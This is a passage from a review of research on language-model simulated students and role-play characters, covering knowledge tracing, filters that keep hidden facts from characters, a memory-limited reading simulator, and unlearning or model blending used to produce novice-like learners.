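*AdaTutor* follows the same order in two calls to the model. The first updates the student's status on each relevant component, and the second uses the updated record to produce both the answer and the reply. For the student's first attempt, before any tutoring, one call does the working in private, and a second, which is instructed not to recalculate or repair anything, turns it into a natural reply.

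Ambati and colleagues tested the updates on 40 cases in which the student had one gap or misconception. They gave five kinds of feedback, each starting from the same first reply.

| Feedback | Cases in which the record changed |
|---|---|
| Addresses the student's difficulty | 40 of 40 |
| Asks the student to try again | 0 of 40 |
| Gives unrelated information | 0 of 40 |
| Addresses a different component | 0 of 40 |
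| Reveals the final answer | 0 of 40 |

These are close to the conditions under which Do and colleagues found that ordinary simulated students re-solved the problem. The result is encouraging, but the update instructions name most of these cases and tell the model not to change the record, so the result shows that a model can follow such rules when updating the record is its only task. A teacher's remarks are often less clear, for example when an explanation is half right or covers only one of two difficulties.

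After hearing the answer, 82.5 per cent of the students repeated it correctly. When they tried again without the answer, only 7.5 per cent were right. The record kept the software from counting a copied answer as learning.

The updated record also helped the students solve new problems. Ambati and colleagues removed the earlier conversation and gave them 300 that needed the component they had just learned. Accuracy was 5.0 per cent with the old record and 67.7 per cent with the updated one. Both figures would have been high if the model had ignored the record and used its own ability.

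But a separate record of what the student knows doesn't ensure that the model will act on it, because the model still does the mathematics and no program checks that it uses the student's method. A model judge rated 270 first replies by students with two to four relevant gaps or misconceptions, and only 58.1 per cent of the replies fitted all of them. The researchers had already discarded misconceptions that the model failed to follow in trial problems. The judgements are uncertain, since pairs of human raters gave the same label for only 41.8 per cent of the components in a smaller sample.

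### Choosing a move before choosing the words

A pupil can know how to do something and still not answer, perhaps because she is bored or unsure. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that records what a pupil knows separately from how she tends to respond. For each mathematics problem, a model lists the knowledge required, and fixed rules show which parts depend on others. The simulator stores the pupil's mastery of each part and updates it every turn. A profile describes how active, persistent and attentive she is, and how well she understands and expresses herself.

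The model first chooses what the pupil will do, such as attempt an answer, ask for help or go off topic. It then writes a reply to fit that choice and revises it if necessary.

To test the simulated replies, the researchers took 1,000 real tutoring conversations from Eedi and stopped each one just before the student spoke. Experts saw the real reply beside a simulated one and tried to tell which was real. They were right 61.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For two earlier simulators, the figures were 63.3 and 65.3 per cent, so the new replies were at best slightly harder to tell from real ones. With samples of this size, the difference from 63.3 could easily be chance.

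The simulated pupils showed a wider range of behaviour, including occasional frustration, which the two other simulators never showed. They also answered correctly more often when their profiles described greater ability. However, misconceptions appeared in only 1.7 per cent of their turns. Chang and colleagues used the simulator to train a tutor, for which varied behaviour may be enough, but a teacher practising how to diagnose a wrong rule would rarely find one.

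### Controlling how a student works

Students writing a program also differ from models in how they get to an answer. They try something, get an error message, change a line and often get the same error again. *BEAGLE* (Wang, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) simulates this process for students writing a physics simulation in Python. It tracks 12 knowledge components, seven in programming and five in physics.

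A controller outside the language model decides what the student does next. It chooses a phase (planning, carrying out the plan, monitoring or reflecting), how long the phase lasts, and what happens at each step within it. If *M*ₙ is the current phase, *D*ₙ its length in steps and *C*ᵢ the action at step *i*, the probability of a whole phase is

P(*M*ₙ | *M*ₙ₋₁) × P(*D*ₙ | *M*ₙ) × Π P(*C*ᵢ | *M*ₙ, *C*ᵢ₋₁),

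where the product runs over the steps. The actions are writing code, debugging it and assessing it. In an ordinary Markov chain, the chance of leaving a phase is the same at every step, so it can't represent a student who is likely to stay stuck for a long time. Drawing the length separately solves this. The researchers set the probabilities from records of real students, with one version for high scorers and one for low scorers.

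A version of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing determines which components the student may use. The system can also block something completely, such as Python's mathematics library. Without that library, the student replaced the cosine of an angle with 1 minus the angle divided by 90, a plausible but wrong approximation. When the student is working impulsively, the system also hides the details of error messages, as if she hadn't read them properly.

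Wang and colleagues split the model's work between a planner, which decides what the student wants to try, and a writer, which turns the plan into code. The writer is supposed to follow the plan even if it is a bad one. This is meant to keep the model from correcting an error that the student should make.

With a plain prompt, the model solved every task in about six steps, and the same type of error recurred in only 7.8 per cent of runs. In *BEAGLE*, errors recurred in 86.2 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 65.3 per cent when one model did both the planning and the writing, which supports separating them. The difference between *BEAGLE* and the plain prompt partly reflects the length of the runs, because there is little time for an error to recur in six steps.

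Removing the knowledge tracing raised the recurrence of mistakes to 90.2 per cent. The record of what the student knows therefore does not make her repeat her mistakes in this system. The comparison has no figure for real students, so a higher rate isn't necessarily more realistic. SimStudent reached 92.0 per cent by applying its rules mechanically, and a model judge gave its traces the lowest possible score for realism.

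In a test, 71 people correctly classified 52.8 per cent of the traces as real or simulated, which is close to chance. They recognised only 43.4 per cent of the simulated traces. This is good evidence that the simulated traces look like a student's work, but people can't tell from a trace whether its errors follow from a particular gap in knowledge.

### Who decides the answer

The designs differ most in how much they leave to the model and in where they use evidence from real students.

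| Design | What decides the answer | When the knowledge state changes | Use of real students' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | A program, by random draws | Never during a test | None |
| Lu and Wang | The model, after reading a list | Never during a test | Comparison of question difficulty |
| Wu and colleagues | The model, after predicting the student's behaviour | Never during the simulation | Building the graph and testing the results |
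| Gao and colleagues | The model, after reading a profile and memory | After each exercise | Setting up the profile |
| Ambati and colleagues | The model, after reading the record | After relevant feedback | None |
| Chang and colleagues | The model, after choosing a kind of behaviour | Every turn | Comparison of single replies |
| Wang and colleagues | The model, within a controller's limits | When the student monitors or reflects | Setting the controller and testing behaviour |

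Only An and colleagues take the choice of answer completely away from the model, and they have no evidence from real students. The work with the most such evidence leaves the choice to the model. A designer could combine the two approaches, for example by estimating the probabilities in a knowledge graph from the kind of records that Wu and colleagues collected. For Raphael, the program could be very short because one formula gives all his answers to subtraction problems.

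### What these designs cost

Much of the work is preparing the content. For the algebra test, a language model drafted the 864 units, the chain for each of 379 questions and the map of wrong options, and people checked them. A new subject would need all of this again. *AdaTutor* automates more of the process. A model splits worked solutions into steps, groups similar steps and names the knowledge component behind each group, which produced 34 components for school arithmetic. Someone still has to review them, and if a component is missing, the pupil can't be made to lack that piece of knowledge.

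Most of these systems are also limited to mathematics or programming, where a solution has clear steps and can be checked with a program or a reference answer. Yuan and colleagues note that writing and discussion need different ways of representing errors. It is hard to say which steps went wrong in a weak essay, or what the essay would have looked like if only one of them had.

Even in subtraction, a teacher can ask a question that the prepared content doesn't cover. If she asks Raphael to draw 182 with blocks or make up a story for 182 − 125, the formula gives no answer, so the model has to improvise from the profile, even though such questions are the point of the exercise.

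Deciding the answer in advance also doesn't control the explanation. The pupil can reach 63 as planned and still diagnose his own error. An and colleagues checked that each explanation ended with the chosen answer, but not whether it sounded like a student. Their design may encourage the problem, because the model is told which step failed and has to describe that error, while a student who makes the error doesn't know that anything has failed.

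*AdaTutor* addresses this by instructing the model to present the wrong method as simply how the student does maths, and never to call it an error. A program could also withhold the diagnosis from the model. The model can word Raphael's answer from "5 take away 2 is 3, 8 take away 2 is 6, answer 63" without being told that he should have borrowed.

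## Restricting what the model is shown

Designers can also withhold facts other than the diagnosis of a pupil's error. If a character isn't supposed to know where a mirror is hidden, the software can remove the location from the text the model receives, instead of including it and telling the model to keep it secret.

An instruction to hold back a fact works only if the model follows it, and Zhang found that this can depend on the layout of the prompt. If the prompt leaves the fact out, the model can't use it. The model may still guess the hiding place, but its guess won't depend on where the mirror really is.

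However, software can withhold only the information it supplies, not what the model learned in training. A model that has to solve 182 − 125 must be shown the problem, and it can then work out that the answer is 57. The method therefore suits secrets in a story and tasks where most of the needed knowledge is in a text, such as a reading test.

### Three filters for one scene

Zhang tested three ways of filtering scenes like the one where Alex mentions the glove in the church while Mira Sen is out of earshot.

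For the *character view*, software rebuilds the scene from the game's records, keeping the events the character can access and replacing the others with whatever the character could still observe. When Mira doesn't hear a remark, she observes nothing of it, so her list of observations is empty. When the companion asked what she had learned, Qwen3.5-9B answered, "I haven't received the latest findings yet; the team members haven't shared them." Given the full scene, the model had repeated the location. When the record marked Mira as able to hear Alex, the view included his remark and she passed it on.

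The *list-first prompt* leaves the filtering to the model. It tells the model to "list only what X can perceive and understand right now", with the character's name in place of X, and then to answer from that list. A correct list for Mira would leave out the glove and the church. But the model has to read the whole scene to write the list, so the list may include them anyway.

A *self-filter* also relies on the model, which writes its own version of the character view before the character speaks. The software doesn't use the access records to remove anything.

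### What the filters remove

Zhang measured net use, the rate at which replies follow the hidden fact after correction for guessing. Across the 11 open-weight models and four kinds of hidden event, the character view lowered net use from 60.7 points to zero. Characters' use of facts they were allowed to know rose by 0.6 points. In the four models that Zhang also tested on searches, the hidden fact no longer affected where characters looked.

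The test's design almost guarantees zero net use, because once the software removes the hidden fact, the model receives the same text in both versions of a scene and any guesses cancel out. It is more informative that characters still reported the permitted facts, because a filter that deleted the whole scene would also bring net use to zero.

The list-first prompt lowered net use by an average of 64.7 per cent in the scenes from Zhang's first study. The reduction is relative, so a model that leaked 80 points would still leak about 28. When a working translator let the character understand foreign speech, the prompt lowered use of that speech by only 2 points.

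The average hides large differences between models. Gemma-4-31B and three others left the hidden facts off their lists and then leaked almost nothing. When the character couldn't understand the speech, GLM-4.7-Flash named hidden facts in 91 per cent of its lists, and six models listed unheard speech as heard in 39 to 93 per cent of cases. Once a hidden fact is on the list, the instruction to answer from the list encourages the model to repeat it.

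Zhang recommends the list for systems that have no record of what a character can access, and advises developers to check it for hidden facts. But checking the list requires knowing what the character could perceive, which such a system doesn't record.

The table compares the self-filter with the character view on six models and 48 scenes.

| Hidden event | Net use: full scene | Net use: self-filter | Net use: character view | Permitted use: full scene | Permitted use: self-filter | Permitted use: character view |
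|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unheard speech | 57.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 | 89.7% | 93.5% | 89.0% |
| Unknown language | 31.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 | 91.5% | 62.9% | 87.8% |
| Hidden action | 45.7 | 22.2 | −0.1 | 79.3% | 81.5% | 80.5% |
| Private message | 56.8 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 94.2% | 53.0% | 90.9% |

The self-filter did little to stop leaks of unheard speech, as in Mira's scene. It removed most leaks of foreign speech and private messages, but it also lowered permitted use by 28.6 and 41.2 points respectively. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, reduced a remark to "Casey says something in Japanese" even when the character understood Japanese, and its permitted use fell from 86 per cent to zero. This model seems to have removed foreign speech whether or not the character could understand it, and a developer who measured only leaks would have counted that as a success.

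### Why deleting the event is worse

Deleting an inaccessible event would be simpler than writing a replacement for it. The two methods are the same for speech out of earshot, but in the other cases the character perceives something, which deletion would leave out.

| Hidden event | What the character view keeps |
|---|---|
| Alex speaks a language the character doesn't know | Alex says something in that language |
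| Alex hides an object out of sight | Alex appears to put something away |
| Alex sends a private message | Alex visibly sends a message |

In a test of four models, characters given these replacements mentioned the observable part of the event in every reply. They did so in 32 per cent of replies when the software deleted the event, and in 73 per cent when they had the full scene.

A character who saw Alex put something away can become suspicious, ask about it or search the room. If the software has deleted the event, the character may say that nothing happened, and a player who watched the same scene will know that this is wrong. Deletion makes the character too ignorant, much like a simulated pupil who fails problems that he can solve according to his profile. Net use was zero and permitted use was 93.3 per cent with both methods, so neither measure would have revealed the difference.

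The character view also depends on correct records. If the game wrongly records that Mira was within earshot, the software will give her the secret, and if it fails to record that she was, she will forget something she heard. The software must also filter the conversation history, because another character may have mentioned the glove while Mira was out of the room. Someone also has to decide what an outsider would notice about each kind of event, which is easy for four templates but much harder for an open-ended story.

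### Facts labelled by who could know them

A novel has no records of who can hear whom, so a designer who wants to filter it has to create them. Tang and colleagues did this for eight novels in a system called ReverieMem. A language model divided each book into scenes and extracted facts, such as that Drebber went to Euston Station in *A Study in Scarlet*. It then labelled each fact with the characters who could know it, and the researchers checked the labels against the text. This produced 12,468 facts for 50 characters.

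A character can come to know a fact in four ways:

- **Taking part:** Stangerson knows that Drebber went to Euston because he travelled with him.
- **Watching:** Jefferson Hope knows because he followed them and saw them arrive.
- **Belonging to an organisation:** In *Around the World in Eighty Days*, members of the Reform Club can know that Phileas Fogg's photograph hangs there.
- **Common knowledge:** Everyone in *Tom Sawyer* can know that summer evenings are long.

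If *V*(*f*) is the set of characters who could know fact *f*, the system searches only

*F*_c = {*f* : *c* ∈ *V*(*f*)}

when it plays character *c*. It also stores a first-person summary of every scene in which the character was present. To answer a question, it first retrieves relevant summaries, uses them to work out which details are missing, and then looks for those details in *F*_c. The prompt tells the model to admit that it doesn't know if the summaries and facts don't support an answer. A third store contains examples of how the character speaks in different moods.

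In *Dracula*, for instance, Dr Seward knows that his escaped patient went to a deserted house, because Seward found him there. He doesn't know whom Lucy has been imitating in private, because she mentions it only in her diary. When asked about both, ReverieMem answered the first question and declined the second. BookWorld, an earlier system for building characters from novels, answered both incorrectly.

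The researchers combined the two abilities in one score. With *n*₁ questions that the character could answer and *n*₂ that it should refuse, the score is

(*n*₁ + *n*₂) / (*n*₁/recall + *n*₂/refusal),

where recall and refusal are the shares of each kind that the system got right. This is a weighted harmonic mean, which stays low if either share is low. The ordinary search over the whole book, which recalled many facts but rarely refused, had a combined score of only 18.9.

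| System | Recall | Refusal | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character description only | 36.4% | 38.2% | 37.2 |
| BookWorld | 41.6% | 35.5% | 38.7 |
| ReverieMem | 68.1% | 81.2% | 73.3 |
| ReverieMem, all facts visible to everyone | 55.0% | 49.8% | 52.6 |
| ReverieMem, random labels | 30.5% | 77.2% | 41.6 |
| ReverieMem without scene summaries | 79.6% | 47.0% | 60.9 |
| ReverieMem without facts | 10.8% | 93.1% | 17.8 |

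The three versions with all the facts (the full system, the one with everything visible and the one with random labels) show that the labels matter. Letting every character search every fact lowered refusal by 31 points. It also lowered recall, perhaps because irrelevant facts crowded out useful ones. With random labels, characters still refused most of the questions they should have refused, but they also lost many facts they needed.

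Leaving forbidden facts out of the prompt doesn't ensure that a character will admit ignorance. When the model received only a character description and no passages from the book, it still answered most of the questions it should have refused. Without the scene summaries, ReverieMem still searched only permitted facts, but it failed to refuse 53 per cent of these questions. The model may have guessed, since every question offered four possible answers besides the refusal. It may also have remembered the books, because novels as famous as *Dracula* are probably in its training data. The refusal rate can't distinguish guessing from remembering, but it would help to check how often the model's answers to these questions were true, or to run the test on a novel written after the model was trained.

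The 81.2 per cent may also be somewhat inflated, because the same kind of judgement about who could know a fact determined both what ReverieMem could retrieve and which questions it should refuse. The researchers made the final decisions themselves and discarded borderline questions. They leave independent labelling to future work, along with stories that have contradictory witnesses or unreliable narrators, where it is hardest to say what a character knows.

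Once the memories exist, using them adds little time. A reply took 6.4 seconds, compared with 5.8 for a simpler version that retrieves material in a single pass. Labelling the book is the most demanding step.

MENTOR, a 2026 system that Zhang describes, keeps a separate memory for each role so that information doesn't pass between them. *DREAM* (2026) stores a story's events with their causes and builds a character's profile from them, partly to keep out knowledge of the future. It reports gains of about 14.5 per cent in storyline consistency and 14.9 per cent in quality on a general role-play test, but these are only indirect evidence that less future knowledge leaks.

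*Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model how to retrieve and use a character's memories and respect their limits. The largest improvements were in selecting the right memories and staying within the character's knowledge. The prompt doesn't require labels for individual facts, but the method still depends on the model following it.

### A reader who keeps only a few facts

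The models in the Norwegian reading test scored far above the children because they had the whole text in front of them. Balog and Bakken therefore built the Cognitively Bounded User Simulator, which takes the text away before the model answers. It works in two stages:

1. The model reads the text and writes down a few facts in its own words, without answering anything.
2. The software removes the text, and the model answers the question as a typical 10- or 11-year-old, using only those facts.

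The limit is based on research on working memory, which holds information while people think. Adults can hold about four items in it, and children of this age can hold no more than that.

The simulator has two reading strategies. In *single-pass reading*, the model chooses four facts before it sees any questions and uses them for every question about the text. In *targeted scanning*, it sees the question first and picks up to two facts that seem relevant. A limit of two is the lowest that still lets the reader combine information from different parts of the text.

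One of the real texts is about unusual New Year's traditions, and a question asks what colour of underwear to wear in Brazil to wish for love. A model that reads the text once might write down four traditions from four countries but leave out the colour, and would then have to guess between yellow, red and green. A model that scans for the answer would probably write down the colour.

The table gives the distance in percentage points from the pupils' average score, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the score distributions, and the correlation with each question's difficulty for the pupils.

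| Model | Gap: single-pass | Gap: scanning | Divergence: single-pass | Divergence: scanning | Correlation: single-pass | Correlation: scanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.7 | 23.8 | 0.093 | 0.475 | 0.301 | 0.455 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 12.4 | 23.7 | 0.170 | 0.467 | 0.377 | 0.417 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.6 | 22.6 | 0.122 | 0.418 | 0.355 | 0.415 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9 | 27.1 | 0.188 | 0.618 | 0.224 | 0.397 |
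| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 3.1 | 23.8 | 0.086 | 0.470 | 0.304 | 0.454 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 9.1 | 28.1 | 0.120 | 0.668 | 0.236 | 0.285 |

The gap was 27 to 30 points with the ordinary fifth-grader prompt. Single-pass reading removed more than half of it for every model and nearly all of it for two, without using any of the pupils' answers. Scanning barely changed the gap. Most of the questions require finding a piece of information, and two facts chosen for that purpose will usually include it.

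### Errors on the wrong questions

Single-pass reading gave realistic scores, but the models still tended to miss different questions from the pupils. Across the six models, the correlation between question difficulty for the model and for the pupils was between 0.224 and 0.377. Random guessing scored higher, at 0.409, and one half of the real pupils reached 0.895 when compared with the other half. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.7-Flash, the correlation was lower than with the ordinary prompt.

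Guessing is a low bar, since its figure probably comes from the question formats. On a second measure, which compares only the order of the questions from easiest to hardest, Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini did slightly better than guessing, but the other four models again did worse.

A likely reason is that the simulator fails when the answer isn't among its four facts, which the model selects for importance. A child may easily remember a funny detail about underwear that a careful summary leaves out. The child may also misread a sentence or misunderstand a word, whereas the model writes down accurate facts. Balog and Bakken acknowledge this and claim only that limiting the amount of information brings the results closer to the pupils', not that the simulator reads like a child.

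Scanning was better than single-pass reading at placing errors on the hard questions. Four of the six models beat guessing on the correlation, and on the 82 questions that require interpretation or judgement, Llama reached 0.556 and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite 0.594. Neither strategy is good at both tasks, so a test maker would choose scanning to find out which questions are hard and single-pass reading to get a realistic spread of scores.

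Changing the number of facts doesn't resolve the conflict. When Balog and Bakken let single-pass readers keep up to 12 facts, the scores moved away from the pupils', while the correlation with question difficulty stayed level or improved. Scanning worked best on both measures with only one fact, but a reader with one fact can't answer questions that combine two.

### Random facts and random mistakes

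To test whether the choice of facts matters, Balog and Bakken had two models write down 12 important facts, then kept four at random. They also compared single-pass reading with *answer-noising*, their control that makes randomly chosen correct answers wrong.

| Model | Method | Gap | Divergence | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Four most important facts | 3.7 | 0.093 | 0.301 | 0.297 |
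| Llama-3.3-70B | Four random facts out of 12 | 0.4 | 0.084 | 0.304 | 0.266 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Answer-noising | 0.1 | 0.102 | 0.216 | 0.065 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Four most important facts | 3.1 | 0.086 | 0.304 | 0.295 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Four random facts out of 12 | 3.0 | 0.100 | 0.316 | 0.260 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Answer-noising | 0.1 | 0.093 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Random facts did about as well as the model's top four. Balog and Bakken conclude that most of the improvement comes from the limit itself rather than from how the model ranks the facts. However, the model had judged all 12 facts important. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a reader remembered trivial details or got some of them wrong, as children do.

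The comparison with answer-noising is less favourable to the simulator. Balog and Bakken argue that random mistakes fail to reproduce the pupils' score distribution, but the simulator does only slightly better by their measure of divergence. Its advantage is clearer in the rank correlation. Answer-noising also requires the designer to know the pupils' average beforehand, whereas the simulator's limit of four facts came from psychology.

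Even without the text, the model has its general knowledge and can rule out unlikely options. It could answer "red" to the question about Brazil just because people associate red with love.

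## Training a model to know or show less

Taking a text away from a model does not change its general knowledge or its skills, such as borrowing in subtraction. To change these, a developer has to change the model's parameters, usually by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

Developers who train a model to know or show less have one of three aims: to remove a skill, to make the model hide it, or to make the model copy real learners regardless of what it knows. Asking the model for 182 − 125 both in and out of the role shows the difference.

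| Aim of the training | Answer as the pupil | Answer as the ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the skill | A wrong answer | A wrong answer |
| Hide the skill | 63 | 57 |
| Copy real pupils | Whatever such pupils write, perhaps "63" or "idk" | Not specified |

A low score in the role doesn't show whether a developer has removed a skill from the model or only hidden it. The model can still reveal a hidden skill when a teacher asks something unexpected, which it can't do if the skill has been removed.

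### Unlearning Python

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model roughly what it would have been if certain material had been left out of its training, without retraining it from scratch. Song, Guo and Lin (2026) used it in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* to create a Python beginner that human students could teach. They worked with Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, and 2,074 multiple-choice questions on 22 programming concepts. They chose the 16 concepts with the most questions for the model to forget.

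| Questions | Number | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Half of those on the 16 target concepts | 903 | Forgetting |
| A tenth of those on the target concepts | 190 | Keeping |
| All of those on the other six concepts | 251 | Keeping |
| The rest of those on the target concepts | 730 | Testing |

Training reduces a number called the loss, which here has two parts. For each question whose answer the model should forget, the software replaces the right answer with three plausible wrong ones, and the first part of the loss grows as the model's choices depart from these. The second part grows if the model gets worse on the questions whose answers it should keep.

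Song and colleagues varied how much the model had to forget, from 10 to 50 per cent of the questions on the target concepts. The original model answered about 85 per cent of the test questions correctly. Averaged over five runs, accuracy fell to about 75 per cent at the 10 per cent setting and was below 50 per cent at settings of 40 per cent and above. The test questions were not among those used for forgetting, so the model did more than memorise wrong answers to particular questions.

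There is no separate score for the six concepts the model was meant to keep, so we can't tell whether it became a beginner in 16 topics or became worse at all multiple-choice questions about Python.

### Forgetting or learning to be wrong

The training target makes "unlearning" a doubtful description. Someone who knows nothing about a four-option question still picks the right answer about a quarter of the time, but a model that matched this target perfectly would never pick it. A model can avoid the right answer most reliably by recognising it. The fall in accuracy would look the same whether the model had lost the concepts or had learned to choose wrong options.

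Asking the model to write a program that needs a forgotten concept would help distinguish these possibilities, because its training did not include writing bad programs. Song and colleagues leave open-ended questions to future work. Because the training target is several wrong answers, the student also has no single misconception for a teacher to find.

Another weakness is that a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rewrites the student's replies during teaching to improve their grammar and tone. It is supposed to preserve their meaning, but it is proficient in Python, so its rewrites can reintroduce expert knowledge. In one example, the student says that a Python keyword hides the original error message and explains fluently that this keeps attackers from reading sensitive information. A reader can't tell how much of that explanation came from the unlearned model. Comparing the replies before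 and after rewriting would show whether rewriting adds knowledge.

The paper's abstract also reports that the unlearned students were more novice-like than prompted ones. But the experiments include no prompted student, and the paper lists that comparison as future work.

### Teaching the student again

Song and colleagues tried two ways of restoring the knowledge after unlearning. In the first, they fine-tuned the model on the right answers to the questions it could no longer answer. In the second, they gave the model lessons with an automated coach, also DeepSeek-V3.2. The model, as the student, answers a question and explains its choice, a model judge rates both, and the coach explains what is wrong. The software then fine-tunes the student on the dialogue, and the student tries the same question again.

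Both methods recovered some but not all of the lost accuracy, and the remaining gap was larger after heavier unlearning. In lessons on Python's error handling, the student from the 10 per cent setting began to improve within the first few rounds, while those from the 30 and 50 per cent settings stayed at low accuracy for much longer.

An advantage of this design over prompting is that the student changes only when teaching changes its parameters. If the unlearning is real, the student can't just work out the right answer when a teacher objects. But the second attempt at a question is weak evidence of learning, since the coach has just discussed the answer. And if the unlearning only suppressed the concepts, a little training may have lifted the suppression rather than taught anything. One control would be to give the student explanations of the same length about an unrelated topic and see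 whether its Python improves anyway.

### Blending a strong model with a weak one

A developer can also lower a model's performance without removing anything from it. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PS²*, combine a strong model with a weak one while they write. At each step, a language model gives every possible next word or word fragment a score, and higher scores become higher probabilities. If *z*ᵤ is the strong model's score for a word and *z*ₗ the weak model's, the blended score is

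*z*(*p*) = (1 − *p*)*z*ₗ + *p* *z*ᵤ,

where *p* runs from 0 (the weak model alone) to 1 (the strong model alone).

Suppose the next word is the answer to 182 − 125 and the only candidates are 57 and 63. The strong model gives 57 a score of 4 and 63 a score of 1, while the weak model gives them 1 and 3. The probability of 57 is *e* raised to its score, divided by the sum of *e* raised to each candidate's score.

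| *p* | Score for 57 | Score for 63 | Probability of 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 27% |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 73% |
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 95% |

Liu and colleagues used Llama models with 3 or 8 billion parameters as the strong partner and one with 1 billion as the weak partner. To make the weak model's mistakes sensible, they fine-tuned it on wrong solutions written by GPT-4o, so they needed no real students' work. Some of these solutions contain a conceptual error, such as a misunderstood principle, and others a procedural one, such as a step carried out wrongly. If a designer has a target score for the simulated student, the software tries many values of *p* on a set of questions and keeps the one that brings the score closest to the target.

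The main test used the simulated students' answers to estimate how difficult questions are. The table gives the correlation between these estimates and the questions' difficulty for real students when the 3-billion-parameter model simulates the students.

| Method | Eedi mathematics | Science, new topics | Science, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same plain prompt each time | 0.309 | 0.173 | 0.019 |
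| Prompt listing the student's knowledge | 0.114 | 0.163 | 0.077 |
| Prompt naming a level | 0.378 | 0.266 | 0.178 |
| Blend, evenly spaced values of *p* | 0.431 | 0.217 | 0.277 |
| Blend, matched to real scores | 0.441 | – | – |

The blend did best in two of the three columns, though a correlation of 0.44 leaves most of the variation in difficulty unexplained. Its clearer advantage is control over how well the student performs. With three, five or seven levels of student on the Eedi questions, accuracy always rose with level. Prompting sometimes produced the wrong order, and when the prompts listed the student's knowledge, the weakest students scored highest.

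In the theory behind the method, Liu and colleagues write that the blend's divergence from the strong model grows with *p*, but by their formula it shrinks as *p* increases, reaching zero at *p* = 1. The method relies on the divergence shrinking, so the error doesn't affect the results.

*p* sets only a general level, which is a limitation for a character like Raphael. Lowering it makes him worse at borrowing, but also at carrying and at number facts, which he is supposed to know. A designer could train the weak model on Raphael's rule alone, but at any value of *p* between 0 and 1 he would then follow the rule on some problems and borrow on others.

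### Rewarding a pupil for changing his mind at the right time

In an early example of training a model to hide knowledge, Shao and colleagues (2023) trained a model to play Beethoven. They used what they called protective scenes, in which someone asks the character about things beyond his time and he is baffled. When asked about Python, the trained model asked what the words in the question meant. Such training does not delete the model's knowledge of programming.

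Do and colleagues need the knowledge to stay, because their pupil has to reach the right answer once feedback addresses his misconception. They first trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on examples of good replies. They then continued the training in two alternative ways, with comparisons or with rewards:

- **Examples:** GPT-4o-mini writes three replies for each problem and each kind of feedback. After targeted feedback, the pupil corrects his answer. After misaligned or generic feedback, he argues, keeps his answer or is confused. GPT-4o-mini also checks the replies and discards those that don't fit, and the model learns to imitate the rest.
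- **Comparisons:** The model trained on the examples produces its own replies, and the software pairs the bad ones with good examples. Training makes the good reply in each pair more likely and the bad one less likely.
- **Rewards:** In reinforcement learning, the model trained on the examples tries several replies to the same feedback, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.

The reward after targeted feedback is 1 if the pupil moves to the right answer and −1 if he doesn't. After the other two kinds of feedback, it is −0.5 if he moves and 0.5 if he doesn't.

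| Pupil | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves to the right answer | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always moves to it | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Moves only after targeted feedback | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

The two pupils who ignore what the teacher says earn nothing on average, as they do on the Selective Flip Score (SFS), the measure of whether a pupil changes his answer for the right reason. The match is exact. If *F*ₜ is the share of replies that move to the right answer after targeted feedback, the average reward for such feedback is *F*ₜ − (1 − *F*ₜ) = 2*F*ₜ − 1. For misaligned feedback it is ½ − *F*ₘ, and for generic feedback ½ − *F*ɢ. With equal numbers of each kind, the overall average is

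⅓[(2*F*ₜ − 1) + (½ − *F*ₘ) + (½ − *F*ɢ)] = ⅔[*F*ₜ − ½(*F*ₘ + *F*ɢ)] = ⅔ SFS.

Any training that raises the average reward therefore raises the score by the same proportion.

Training on examples alone brought most of the improvement. On the Malrule problems, it raised the score by 0.555 for Qwen3-4B and 0.447 for Llama-3.1-8B. On the Eedi questions, the gains were 0.250 and 0.090. Eedi has 155 categories of misconception and Malrule only 21, so it is harder to tell on Eedi whether a comment fits the pupil's error. Training on comparisons changed little. Reinforcement learning helped more consistently, but after it Llama-3.1-8B also gave in to misaligned feedback more often on Eedi.

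A model can easily learn to keep its answer after generic feedback, which says only that the answer is wrong. Misaligned feedback is a better test because it is as specific as targeted feedback. Answer changes after misaligned feedback also fell sharply, which suggests that the models learned to compare the feedback with the error.

Models trained on one of the two collections also improved substantially on the other, although the problems and the lists of misconceptions differ. Both collections cover mathematics, so this doesn't show that the improvement would carry over to history or programming. The training also treats a pupil who never benefits from a misaligned hint as ideal, and no data from real children supports that.

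### Rewarding consistency

Abdulhai and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, but with their consistency scores as the reward. They report that this reduced inconsistency by more than 55 per cent in simulated patients, students and conversation partners.

Rewarding every line that fits the character's description suits Raphael, who should never learn to borrow. For a pupil who is supposed to learn, this reward conflicts with the one Do and colleagues use, because the consistency scores count even a justified change as an error. Rewarding agreement with earlier lines could also make an early leak permanent.

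### Learning from real students' words

To copy real learners, a developer needs records of what they said or did. Scarlatos and colleagues fine-tuned two small Llama models on 1,147 mathematics dialogues between human tutors and students. The larger one, with 8 billion parameters, did the same kind of thing as the real student, such as answering or going off topic, in 68 per cent of turns. The best prompted model without information from the rest of the dialogue did so in 58 per cent, although it was much larger.

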